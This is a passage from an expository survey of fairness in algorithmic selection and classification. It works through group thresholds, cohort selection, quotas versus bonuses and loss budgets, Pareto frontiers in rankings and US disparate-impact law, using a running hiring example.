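| 1 | 23 | +23 |
| 2 | 33 | +10 |
| 3 | 28 | −5 |
| 4 | 8 | −20 |

The best option is to accept two from each group. N3 and N4 lose their places and P2 gains one, so the number accepted falls from five to four and the net value falls by 20.

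Equal selection rates can also raise the number accepted, depending on the cost.

| Cost per person | Accepted without the constraint | Accepted with equal rates | Net value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 75 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 88 | 2 | 0 | 9 |

At a cost of 88, N1 and N2 are worth accepting, but the company would have to accept P1 and P2 as well, or accept just N1 and P1. Either choice loses money, so it accepts nobody. The two strongest candidates lose their places, and no protected candidate gains one. This is an extreme case of levelling down, making groups equal by making the better-off group worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* attributes levelling down to maximising accuracy while enforcing equality.

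Even when capacity is fixed, an institution may leave places empty. In the hiring simulations of *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025), the best policy with equal selection rates stops benefiting from extra capacity after about six places if the scores are heavily biased against one group. It leaves the remaining places unfilled to keep the rates equal.

The wording of the group constraint matters more when k is not fixed. If the company only has to accept at least two protected candidates, it can keep the original five people and add P2, which lowers the net value by 5, to 48. With k fixed, it could meet that minimum only by replacing someone.

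A cost per person may not give an institution much control over how many people it selects. *Sequential Cohort Selection under Uncertainty* (Yiepnou and Dimitrakakis, 2025) uses one in simulated university admissions, because a strict quota can be hard to set before a university knows how good its applicants are. The value of a class is the sum, over several courses, of the logarithm of its members' combined grades, minus a cost c per student. Raising c from 0.001 to 0.1 reduced the share admitted by a neural network from 85.3% to 65.7%, but reduced the share admitted by a simpler logistic model only from 80.2% to 78.3%. The logarithm also makes each student worth less as the class grows, so the cost doesn't translate directly into a cut-off score.

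### A separate threshold for each group

When values simply add up, the best selection with equal rates has a separate cut-off for each group. The thresholds come from putting a price λ on the difference between the two selection rates. The company then maximises

net value − λ × (share of unprotected candidates accepted − share of protected candidates accepted).

Let c be the cost per person, and let the groups have n_N unprotected and n_P protected members. Accepting an unprotected candidate with score q changes the total by q − c − λ/n_N, and accepting a protected one changes it by q − c + λ/n_P. The company should therefore accept

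- unprotected candidates who score above c + λ/n_N;
- protected candidates who score above c − λ/n_P.

If the thresholds for some multiplier make the two rates equal, no other set with equal rates has a higher net value than the set they select. The selected set has the highest possible total of net value and the multiplier term. That term is zero for every set with equal rates, so any such set with a higher net value would also have a higher total, which would be a contradiction.

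In the company's pool, a price of 48 gives thresholds of 75 + 12 = 87 and 75 − 12 = 63, which select N1, N2, P1 and P2. Any price between 40 and 60 selects the same four.

The thresholds move in opposite directions, and the smaller group's threshold moves further. If one fifth of the pool were protected, that group's threshold would fall four times as far as the other group's would rise. The average threshold, weighted by group size, stays equal to the cost.

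This problem closely resembles classification. Suppose we have each person's probability η of being qualified and want to classify as many people correctly as possible. Selecting a person instead of rejecting them changes the expected number of correct decisions by 2η − 1, which is positive when η is above one half. Maximising accuracy under a fairness constraint is therefore fair selection with η as the score and a penalty of one half for each person selected. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) gives the thresholds on η as 1/2 + t/(2p) for one group and 1/2 − t/(2p) for the other, where p is the group's share of the population and t acts as the Lagrange multiplier for the fairness constraint.

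*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) proves that group thresholds are also optimal for a wider family of fairness measures. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) describes a version in which the rates can differ by up to a tolerance δ, and the accuracy lost depends on δ. Other classifiers are trained with a limit on the lost accuracy instead.

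### Detention before trial

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) derived group thresholds for a judge deciding which defendants to detain before trial, where being selected is a harm. The score is the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and c is the expected number of prevented crimes needed to justify detaining one person.

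Without a fairness constraint, the best rule detains everyone whose risk is at least c. With equal detention rates, the proof has two steps.

1. For any common rate, the best rule detains the riskiest people in each group, which gives one threshold per group.
2. As the rate rises, each additional person detained is less risky than the one before, while the cost per person stays the same. The net benefit therefore rises to a single peak and then falls, as in the company's table, so there is one best rate.

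*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) uses the same reduction to a single rate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that risk varies continuously, so thresholds that give equal rates always exist. In a small pool with groups of different sizes, the rates may never match exactly except at 0% and 100%.

They also consider predictive equality, which requires equal detention rates among people who would not commit a violent crime. Suppose a rule detains some low-risk people in a group while releasing some high-risk ones. A smaller share of the high-risk people are harmless, so the judge can release some low-risk people and detain a larger number of high-risk ones without detaining more harmless people overall. The net increase in detentions consists entirely of people who would have offended, which improves the rule. The best rule must therefore again be a threshold for each group.

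In their model, a cost per person and a fixed proportion selected are interchangeable. Each cost corresponds to exactly one proportion, but that proportion depends on the fairness constraint. In the company's pool, a cost of 75 corresponds to selecting five people without a constraint and four with equal rates. An institution may therefore miss the best selection if it uses the cost to decide how many people to select, then adds the constraint without changing that number.

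Corbett-Davies and colleagues used data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to estimate how much violent crime would increase under fair detention rules. They held the detention rate at 30% and compared each fair rule with the single threshold that prevented the most violent crime.

| Constraint | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
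|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not reoffend, it detained 32% and 14%. Reoffending here means being arrested for a violent crime within two years, so these figures also depend on whom the police arrest.

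According to the paper, a single threshold satisfies another idea of equality because it holds everyone to the same standard of risk. Group thresholds don't, so in the company's pool N3 is rejected with 85 points while P2 is accepted with 70. But a single threshold can also hide discrimination if someone has manipulated the scores. In a hypothetical example from the paper, 20% of each racial group would reoffend, and the court detains anyone whose estimated risk is at least 30%. The algorithm assigns black defendants risks of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores individual differences among white defendants and assigns them all 20%. The estimates are right on average for each group, yet the court detains only black defendants.

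### From a fair classifier to exactly k people

*Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models* (Khalili, Zhang and Abroshan, 2021) shows that an institution with a fixed number of places may not select a diverse set of people if it trains a fair classifier and accepts applicants until the places run out. In the paper's example, 100 qualified applicants compete for three positions, and 90 of them come from one group. A classifier that accepts all 100 treats the groups equally, but filling the positions at random from those 100 gives all three to the larger group about 73% of the time.

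The result can be more extreme if the institution chooses the most accurate thresholds. Khalili and colleagues tested this with US credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, for a population that was 88% white and 12% black. Applicants arrived one at a time until one of them got the only place. The fairness rule was equal opportunity, which requires qualified people in both groups to be accepted at the same rate, here with a tolerance of 0.001. The most accurate thresholds were 99.5 for both groups, and the chance that the place went to a qualified black applicant was practically zero. So few people scored above 99.5 that both acceptance rates were close to zero, and therefore almost equal, much as they would be if the institution accepted nobody.

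Their alternative, equal selection, requires the place to be equally likely to go to a qualified member of each group. It lowered the thresholds to 98 for white applicants and 65 for black applicants, and the chance of choosing a qualified person fell from 99.0% to 96.6%. This rule demands much more than proportional representation. Because there are about seven times as many white applicants as black applicants, an average black applicant has roughly seven times an average white applicant's chance of getting the place.

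Another difficulty is choosing exactly k people while giving similar people similar chances. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) calls this the cohort selection problem. It starts from a classifier that makes random decisions and already meets the fairness condition, which is that any two people's chances of a yes differ by no more than a specified measure of how different the people are. The institution must keep to this condition when it selects the k people.

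Suppose eight equally good applicants queue for two places, and a classifier accepts each with probability one half. If the company goes down the queue until it has selected two people, accepting the last ones automatically if needed to fill both places, the first applicant has a 50% chance of selection and the last about 6%, solely because of their positions in the queue.

Dwork and Ilvento shuffle the queue first, which gives each of the eight a 25% chance. For applicants who differ, the proof pairs every order with the one in which two people, u and v, swap places. The chance that u gets in under the first order differs from the chance that v gets in under the second by no more than the difference between the classifier's probabilities of accepting them. Averaging over all orders preserves this bound.

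The method can also be adapted to applicants who arrive one at a time, even in an order chosen by an adversary, as long as the company knows how many there will be. If the company doesn't know the number and must decide immediately, no method works against such an order, because even with a rule that is fair for n applicants, the company can't know whether another one is coming.

### Adding quality to cohort selection

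Choosing k people at random also solves the cohort selection problem, since everyone has the same chance. In *Fair and Useful Cohort Selection*, Bairaktari, Langton and colleagues (2020) therefore look for the fair method with the highest expected total score. They use the classifier's probability of a yes as each person's score and require that no two people's chances of selection differ by more than their scores do.

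The best method shifts all the probabilities by the same amount, setting any that fall below 0 to 0 and any that rise above 1 to 1, so that they add up to k. In the company's pool, dividing the scores by 100 gives probabilities that add up to 6.08. To select four people, the company subtracts 0.26 from each probability.

| Candidate | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
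| Chance of selection | 69% | 64% | 59% | 54% | 52% | 44% | 34% | 24% |

The expected summed score is 320.3, compared with 304 for a completely random choice and 350 for the top four. Raising it would require moving selection probability from weaker to stronger candidates, but the gaps between their probabilities are already as large as the rule allows.

Drawing each person separately with these probabilities could select anywhere from zero to eight people. The method instead adjusts two probabilities at a time, keeping their sum and each person's average probability unchanged. N1 and N2 start at 0.69 and 0.64, so one of them moves to 1 and the other to 0.33, with N1 getting the 1 about 54% of the time. Repeating this step leaves exactly four people with a probability of 1.

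Bairaktari and colleagues compare this with the shuffled queue in an example with three candidates, two places and scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Their method always takes the strongest candidate and picks one of the others at random, for an expected sum of 1.5. The shuffled queue sometimes leaves out the strongest candidate, which lowers its expected sum to about 1.46.

Oddly, the rule can lower the expected sum when a candidate improves. With scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 and two places, the expected sum is 1.3175. If the weakest candidate's score rises to 0.3, the expected sum falls to 1.2975, because that candidate's chance of selection more than doubles and the others' chances fall.

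When applicants arrive one at a time, Bairaktari and colleagues let the institution put some on hold instead of deciding immediately. If the institution tolerates a small error ε in the fairness condition, it never needs to keep more than a constant multiple of k + 1/ε applicants on hold.

None of these methods guarantees a group a minimum number of places, and adding a quota can make individual fairness impossible. Dwork and Ilvento give an example in which group B is five times as large as group A but has the same distribution of ability. With 5 people in A, 25 in B and ten places, a rule that reserves half the places for A admits everyone in A. That leaves five places for the 25 people in B, whose average chance is one in five. At least one of them therefore has a chance of one in five or less, while someone equally able in A is certain to get in.

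## Is a cap on lost quality the same as a fairness constraint?

An institution that cares about both quality and fairness can require a minimum level of fairness and maximize quality within that requirement, or it can cap the quality it will give up and maximize fairness within that cap. For any single pool of candidates, both approaches can reach the same outcomes. The outcomes can differ when the institution fixes its rule before it sees the pool.

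### Four formulations

Let U(s) be the quality of an outcome s and F(s) its fairness. For the company with four interviews, U can be the summed score of the people it invites and F the number of protected candidates among them. The total loss is U* − U(s), where U* is the highest possible quality.

| Formulation | Problem |
|---|---|
| Fairness constraint | Maximise U(s) subject to F(s) ≥ f |
| Loss budget | Maximise F(s) subject to U* − U(s) ≤ ε |
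| Two limits | Find any s with F(s) ≥ f and U* − U(s) ≤ ε |
| Weighted sum | Maximise U(s) + λF(s) |

Zehlike and colleagues mention a bounded-loss variant, in which the task is to find a ranking that respects in-group order, passes the fairness test in every prefix and keeps the selection loss, the ordering loss or both within ε. This variant sets constraints but maximises nothing, so there may be no solution or several. If the company wants at least two protected candidates and a total loss of at most 10, no set qualifies, because any set with two protected candidates loses at least 17 points. If it wants at least one protected candidate and a loss of at most 20, it can invite N1, N2, N3 and P1 (a loss of 2) or N1, N2, P1 and P2 (a loss of 17), and the formulation gives no reason to prefer either.

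Setting two limits doesn't make the computation easier. If a program could quickly tell whether both limits can be met, the company could use it to find the smallest loss for two protected candidates by trying different budgets. The loss in its pool is a whole number from 0 to 92, so halving the range each time takes at most seven tries. A loss budget doesn't avoid the difficulty of overlapping groups either, because finding the k people who represent the most groups is NP-hard even when all scores are equal.

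### Why a constraint and a budget reach the same outcomes

An outcome is on the Pareto frontier if no other outcome is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Every such outcome solves both the constraint problem and the budget problem, for suitable limits.

1. Set f = F(s). If some outcome met this constraint with a higher quality than s, it would be better than s in quality and no worse in fairness. No such outcome exists, so s solves the constraint problem.
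2. Set ε = U* − U(s). If some outcome stayed within this budget and was fairer than s, it would be better than s in fairness and no worse in quality. Again, no such outcome exists, so s solves the budget problem.

The proof assumes nothing about groups or scores, so it works equally well for sets, rankings, exposure and any of the three losses.

The converse can fail when there are ties. Suppose P1 had scored 80, the same as N4. With no minimum for protected candidates, N1 to N4 would solve the constraint problem with a summed score of 350. But N1, N2, N3 and P1 would have the same summed score and include one more protected candidate, so N1 to N4 would not be on the frontier. The company can fix this by choosing the fairest of the sets that tie for the highest quality.

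Ties matter more with a budget, because fairness is often a count and many sets have the same count. With a budget of 30 points, the company can select two protected candidates but not three. Five sets have two protected candidates and lose at most 30 points. One of them, N1, N4, P1 and P2, loses 27 points when 17 would have been enough. The company therefore needs a second instruction, to choose the set with the smallest loss among the fairest sets. Requiring in-group order has the same effect here, since N1, N2, P1 and P2 is the only one of the five sets that respects it.

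With these tie-breaks, each set on the frontier corresponds to one quota and a range of budgets.

| Protected candidates | Total loss | Quota | Loss budget | Bonus per protected candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Below 2 | Below 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 to just under 17 | 2 to 15 |
| 2 | 17 | 2 | 17 to just under 47 | 15 to 30 |
| 3 | 47 | 3 | 47 to just under 92 | 30 to 45 |
| 4 | 92 | 4 | 92 or more | Above 45 |

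The last column is the weighted sum. Adding λ to the total for each protected interviewee is the same as adding λ points to every protected candidate's score and then taking the top four. At the ends of each range, two sets tie.

### Rules that agree on one pool

A quota of two, a budget of 17 points and a bonus of 20 points all select N1, N2, P1 and P2. The bonus raises P1 to 98 points and P2 to 90, both above N3's 85.

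*Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (2019) proves that this kind of match always exists between quotas and bonuses. To replace a bonus with a quota, the university notes what share of the places each group receives under the bonus, then sets a cut-off for each group that admits exactly that share. A bonus doesn't change the order within a group, so the cut-offs admit the same people. A similar argument shows how to replace a quota with a bonus. But the university must know the score distribution to find the matching quota or bonus, and next year's distribution may be different.

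The table shows how many protected candidates each of the company's existing rules would select from two new pools, with the total loss in brackets. Every protected candidate scores 10 points less than before in one pool and 15 points more in the other.

| Protected candidates' scores | Quota of 2 | Budget of 17 | Bonus of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 (17) | 2 (17) | 2 (17) |
| 10 points lower | 2 (37) | 1 (12) | 1 (12) |
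| 15 points higher | 2 (0) | 3 (15) | 3 (15) |

Under the quota, the company always gets its two protected candidates, but in the weaker year it gives up more than twice as much quality to get them. The budget limits the quality lost in each year's group, and the bonus limits the quality lost for each place, but under either one the number of protected candidates varies. In the stronger year, the company gives up no quality under the quota, and a fair tie-break would achieve the same result.

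The budget and the bonus give the same results in this table, but they aren't equivalent either. Suppose there are two copies of every candidate and eight interviews. The bonus of 20 now selects four protected candidates, the same share as before, at a total loss of 34. A budget of 17 allows only two, so a company that caps total loss would have to scale its budget with the number of places.

A cap on selection loss, however, leads to the same selection as a bonus of the same size in every pool, as long as there are two groups, in-group order holds and ties go to the protected group. With a bonus of 20, a protected candidate can displace an unprotected one only if the gap between their scores is at most 20, so the selection loss never exceeds 20. Protected candidates keep replacing unprotected ones until the next exchange would involve a larger gap. The company would make the same selection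 if it maximised the number of protected interviewees subject to a selection loss of at most 20.

Hertweck, Castillo and Mathioudakis (2020), in *Towards Data-Driven Affirmative Action Policies under Uncertainty*, point out that applicants need to know the admission rules before they apply, so universities often have to set the rules without knowing how the applicants to each programme will score. They train a predictive model on past admissions to choose a number of bonus points that should help the disadvantaged group consistently.

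Which rule is better also depends on the institution's attitude to risk. Çelebi and Flynn, in *Adaptive Priority Mechanisms*, show that a fixed bonus is optimal only if the institution is neutral about risk to diversity, so that an unusually diverse year makes up for an unusually uniform one, and a quota only if it is extremely averse to that risk. For institutions in between, they propose a bonus that depends on how many members of the group are already selected.

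Suppose the company gives 40 points to the first protected candidate, 30 to the second, 10 to the third and none to the fourth. It would invite two protected candidates from the original pool, and would still invite two if their scores fell by 10 points. If their scores fell by 30 points, it would invite one, at a loss of 32. In that case the quota would still require two, at a loss of 77, while under the fixed bonus of 20 the company would invite none.

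### Where weighted sums fail

In the company's pool, every set on the frontier is best for some bonus, because each reserved place lowers total quality by at least as much as the one before. When groups overlap, some sets on the frontier may not be best for any bonus.

Suppose an institution has two places and four candidates. Candidates x and y both score 10 and belong to no protected group. Candidate a scores 6 and belongs to group A, and candidate b scores 4 and belongs to both A and B. Let F be the number of groups represented.

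| Set | Quality (U) | Groups represented (F) | U + 2F | U + 3F | U + 4F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| x, a | 16 | 1 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| x, b | 14 | 2 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| a, b | 10 | 2 | 14 | 16 | 18 |

The set {x, a} is on the frontier, since no other set represents a group at a smaller loss. An institution that requires at least one group to be represented will choose it, and so will one that caps the loss at 4 points. But no λ makes the weighted sum select {x, a}, because it beats {x, y} only if λ is at least 4 and beats {x, b} only if λ is at most 2. The weighted sum selects {x, y} when λ is below 3 and {x, b} when λ is above 3.

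This happens because representing the first group lowers quality by 4 points, while representing the second lowers it by only 2 more, since b counts towards both. If we plot quality against fairness, {x, a} lies below the straight line between {x, y} and {x, b}. Maximising a weighted sum means sliding a straight line across the plot until it touches the last achievable point, which can't be a point that lies below the line between two others.

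The frontier can also have a dent when groups don't overlap, if the institution measures quality by selection loss. Suppose N2 had scored 86 instead of 90 and P3 had scored 70 instead of 60. The selection losses for one, two and three protected candidates would be 2, 15 and 16, so the second protected candidate would add 13 points of loss and the third only 1. No weighted sum based on selection loss would then lead the institution to select exactly two protected candidates, although one based on total loss still could.

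An institution can reach points in a dent if it stops giving the same reward for each unit of fairness. If it adds 5 points for the first group represented and nothing for the second, {x, a} scores 21, ahead of {x, y} with 20 and {x, b} with 19. Çelebi and Flynn's changing bonuses work the same way. But the institution must then choose a whole schedule of rewards, which may be harder to justify than a single fairness minimum or a single cap on lost quality.

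### Mixing outcomes at random

Randomising removes the dents in the frontier. If the institution tosses a coin to choose between {x, y} and {x, b}, the expected quality is 17 and the expected number of groups is 1. On average this beats {x, a}, which has the same number of groups but a quality of 16. The set of achievable averages is convex, because mixing two options can produce any point on the straight line between their averages. Every point on the frontier therefore maximises some weighted sum of quality and number of groups.

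A weight still may not identify a single outcome. At λ = 3, {x, y}, {x, b} and all mixtures of the two have a weighted sum of 20. To choose among them, the institution needs a constraint or a budget. With a budget of 4 points for the average loss, for instance, it would choose {x, b} two thirds of the time and represent 1.33 groups on average. A single draw loses either nothing or 6 points, so it would exceed the budget two thirds of the time.

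A search engine that answers the same query thousands of times can average exposure over many rankings. Singh and Joachims's linear programme finds one point on the frontier between fairness and utility. *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* (Kletti, Renders and Loiseau, 2022) computes the whole frontier at once. It sets a target exposure for each individual, such as a share proportional to their score, and measures unfairness by the Euclidean distance between the average exposures and the targets.

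They keep only each candidate's average exposure, not the probability that each candidate gets each place, so n candidates need n numbers rather than n². Each fixed ranking is then a point in n-dimensional space, and mixtures of rankings fill the solid between those points. They call this solid the expohedron. For three candidates it is a flat hexagon. A point lies inside if the exposures add up to the total that all the places offer and no group of i candidates gets more than the top i places offer.

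The method traces the frontier as follows.

1. Start at the target, where unfairness is zero.
2. Shift exposure towards candidates with above-average scores and away from the others, in proportion to how far each score is from the average, until reaching the edge of the expohedron.
3. Continue along the edge in the direction that raises quality fastest, turning whenever a new limit stops the movement.
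4. Stop at the ranking by score.

This works because points of equal quality lie on a plane, and points of equal unfairness lie on a sphere around the target. The fairest point on a plane is where the smallest sphere touches it, and that point lies straight out from the target in the direction of the scores.

Take N1, N2 and P1, with scores of 95, 90 and 78, and the DCG weights 1, 0.631 and 0.5 for the three places.

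| Point on the frontier | Exposure of N1 | Exposure of N2 | Exposure of P1 | Discounted score | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, proportional to score | 0.770 | 0.729 | 0.632 | 188.0 | 0 |
| Corner | 0.870 | 0.761 | 0.500 | 190.1 | 0.169 |
| Ranking by score | 1.000 | 0.631 | 0.500 | 190.8 | 0.283 |

Starting from the target, P1 loses exposure to N1 and N2 until it is always ranked last, which is the corner. After that, exposure can shift only between N1 and N2. The frontier therefore has two straight segments, one from the target to the corner and one from the corner to the end of this second shift, and the institution chooses between them. The discounted score rises by 2.1 points along the first segment and by only 0.7 along the second.

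Kletti and colleagues turn a point into rankings by drawing a line from one ranking through the point to the far side of the expohedron, then repeating this on smaller and smaller faces. This takes at most n rankings, far fewer than the Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition may need. The corner in the table needs only two rankings, with N1, N2, P1 used about 65% of the time and N2, N1, P1 the rest.

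Both steps take about n² log n operations. On a standard set of web search queries, computing the whole frontier took 0.02 seconds on average, compared with 15 seconds for a program that maximised weighted sums with different weights. The decomposition took 0.5 seconds instead of 29. Both methods find the same frontier because the problem is convex.

Kletti and colleagues also recommend delivering the rankings in an evenly spaced sequence instead of drawing them at random. Ten tosses of a fair coin give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time, whereas alternating heads and tails gives five every time. In their experiments, average exposures approached the targets faster with an evenly spaced sequence.

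The method assumes that stronger candidates have targets at least as high as weaker ones, and that the attention a candidate gets depends only on their place in the ranking. *Pareto-Optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Rankings with a DBN Exposure Model* (2022), by the same researchers, drops the second assumption. A recruiter who finds a good candidate at the top may stop reading, so a candidate's exposure also depends on who is ranked above them. The probabilities of a candidate getting each place are then not enough to determine their exposure, so the linear programme doesn't work. A modified expohedron still gives the exact frontier in about n³ steps.

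Many different individual exposures give the same group total, so the simple path from the target no longer applies to groups. *Towards Efficient Pareto-optimal Utility-Fairness between Groups in Repeated Rankings* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) shows that optimal points for group targets lie on the surface of the expohedron. It approximates the frontier by following a curve on the sphere around the expohedron. More points along the curve give a closer approximation but take longer to compute.

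### A pair of classifiers

Fair classification has the same two formulations. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, train one classifier to be as accurate as possible under a fairness constraint and another to be as fair as possible under a cap on lost accuracy.

Their classifiers draw a boundary between people who get a yes and people who get a no. They want to limit the ratio between the groups' acceptance rates, as the four-fifths rule does, but that ratio is hard to optimise. It doesn't change when the boundary moves without crossing anybody, so it gives a program no direction in which to move the boundary. They instead use the covariance between group membership and a person's distance from the boundary, which is positive on the yes side and negative on the no side. If members of one group tend to be further towards the yes side, the covariance is far from zero.

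Let L(θ) be the training error of a classifier with settings θ, and let θ* be the settings with the smallest error. The two problems are

- minimise L(θ), with the covariance between −c and c;
- minimise the absolute covariance, with L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ)L(θ*).

Here γ is the largest allowed increase in error, as a fraction of the original error. With γ = 0, the program searches for the fairest classifier among those as accurate as the original.

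Both problems are convex, so each solution of the first is on the Pareto frontier between training error and covariance. Zafar and colleagues note that a penalty in the objective can replace the constraint. A solution on this frontier isn't guaranteed to give the best trade-off between accuracy and acceptance rates. In their data, a smaller covariance went with more equal acceptance rates, but they have no formula that links the two.

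They also propose a separate limit for each person: L_i(θ) ≤ (1 + γ_i)L_i(θ*), where L_i is the error for person i. If γ_i is zero, the classifier can't lower that person's chance of being accepted. In one experiment, they tried to predict which of 41,188 bank customers would sign up for a savings deposit, with customers aged 25 to 60 as the protected group. Under a fairness constraint, the most accurate classifier equalised the acceptance rates only by rejecting people in the other group who would otherwise have been accepted. A bank looking for new customers might not want that. With individual limits that protected everyone in the other group who had already been accepted, the classifier accepted more people from both groups, but it was less accurate for the same ratio between the acceptance rates.

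Such individual budgets work only if the number of acceptances is flexible. If the company has exactly four interviews and promises one to each of the original top four, none is left for a protected candidate.

### Business necessity in US law

Zafar and colleagues designed the accuracy cap with a rule of US employment law in mind. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court applied Title VII to requirements that look neutral but exclude one group more than another. This unequal effect is called disparate impact, as opposed to disparate treatment, where an employer treats people differently because of their group. Duke Power had required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test, and neither was significantly related to doing the job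 well.

Since 1991, the statute has set out three steps for a disparate-impact case:

1. The person complaining shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative practice with less impact.

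The last step resembles a loss budget. Once the employer has established what performance it needs, the question is whether it could meet that need in a less discriminatory way. Zafar and colleagues therefore describe the doctrine as requiring the least possible disparate impact under given performance constraints.

The match is only approximate. The statute sets no value for ε, and it applies to choices between practices, such as two different tests, rather than between sets of people. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or use different cut-offs, by race or sex. An American company therefore couldn't give 20 extra points on a hiring test to candidates of one race, even if that would reduce the impact with the least loss of quality. Zafar and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty because their classifiers use group membership during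 training but not when deciding about a person.

The federal government has largely turned against disparate-impact liability since 2025. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), Executive Order 14281 directs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop such claims from its enforcement. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program notes that in December 2025 the Justice Department, without public comment, removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the part of the act that covers organisations receiving federal money. Other departments followed, and the National Law Review reports that the Labor Department's rule expressly removed the duty to review less discriminatory alternatives.

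The Justice Department then turned to employment. In June 2026, its Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they allowed liability without regard to an employer's likely intent. The Office argued that this pressures employers to make decisions by race. Its main example was *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that the city had violated Title VII because it had no strong basis in evidence for fearing disparate-impact liability.

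The opinion would change both steps that matter here. To establish business necessity, an employer would only need to show that its practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. An alternative would have to be "equally effective", a phrase the Office adds in brackets to its summary of the statute. This sets ε to zero, so no loss is allowed. The company could then invite a protected candidate only to break a tie, and its original pool has no tie at the cut-off.

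The Office also regards race-neutral measures as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, a classifier trained to narrow a racial gap could be unlawful even if it never receives an applicant's race.

Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former agency leaders dispute the opinion. They argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the rules on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible. They also criticise the Office for relying on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci*, and object to the presumption that selection procedures are job-related.

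In December 2026 the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the selection guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The National Law Review had reported in July that the EEOC said rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) explains that employers are still liable for disparate impact under Title VII and under state and local laws, although federal enforcement priorities may change. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring their selection procedures for this reason. Whether an alternative may leave the employer any worse off is therefore still an open question for the courts.

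### How much quality is too much to lose?

A loss budget starts from the most accurate outcome. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Consider the Alternatives*, question this starting point because, if the data are heavily biased, every accurate classifier may be very unfair, and a cap on lost accuracy would then rule out all the fair ones.

They propose to compare each classifier with its alternatives instead. A fairer alternative disqualifies a classifier if it gains enough fairness for the accuracy it loses. A parameter γ, unrelated to the one above, sets how many units of fairness must be gained for each unit of accuracy lost. At γ = 0, any gain in fairness justifies any loss of accuracy. As γ grows without limit, a fairer alternative must also be at least as accurate to disqualify a classifier. The institution then uses the most accurate classifier that no alternative disqualifies.

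With a fixed exchange rate between points and protected places, this method gives the same result as the weighted sum. If the company values a protected place at 20 points, a selection with one protected candidate disqualifies a selection with none, because adding the first loses only 2 points. A selection with two disqualifies a selection with one, because adding the second loses 15. A selection with three doesn't disqualify a selection with two, because adding the third loses 30. The company therefore selects N1, N2, P1 and P2, as it did with the bonus of 20. By the same reasoning, the method would never choose {x, a}.

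Unlike the weighted sum, Rothblum and Yona's approach takes account of which group is at a disadvantage. Suppose two classifiers are equally accurate, and one favours group S as much as the other favours group T. If unfairness is just the size of the gap, neither is better than the other, and both may be on the Pareto frontier. Under Rothblum and Yona's approach, members of T can object to the first by pointing to the second, and members of S can do the reverse, so neither is acceptable. This can leave no acceptable classifier in the original collection, but Rothblum and Yona prove that some random mixture of its classifiers is always acceptable.

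They also convert accuracy and fairness into comparable units, so that one regulator could set γ for many different tasks. For squared error, an accuracy loss of a counts as

√(γ × 2a/η),

where η is the share of the population that belongs to a given group and has a positive outcome, taken for whichever group has the smaller share. This makes the most accurate possible predictor acceptable at γ = 1.

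In their example, a standard program predicts who has a high income with a squared error of 0.149. Among people with high incomes, men's scores are on average 0.11 higher than women's. A fairer program has an error of 0.150 and a gap of 0.051. With η at about 0.03, the fairer program disqualifies the standard one only if γ is below 0.05, that is, if fairness is more than 20 times as important as accuracy. This condition is surprisingly strict, given that the fairer program halves the gap while raising the error by less than 1%. It is so strict because the square root in the conversion magnifies small losses of accuracy. A regulator would have to understand this before choosing γ.

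For some measures, no sensible conversion exists. Suppose a bank knows only which group each applicant belongs to, and 49% of one group and 51% of the other would repay a loan. To make the fewest errors, the bank would reject everyone in the first group and accept everyone in the second. Tossing a coin for each applicant would close this gap and raise the error rate only from 49% to 50%. Rothblum and Yona prove that when accuracy means the share of correct decisions, no reasonable conversion makes the most accurate classifier acceptable at γ = 1 in every case.

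### A different idea of fairness

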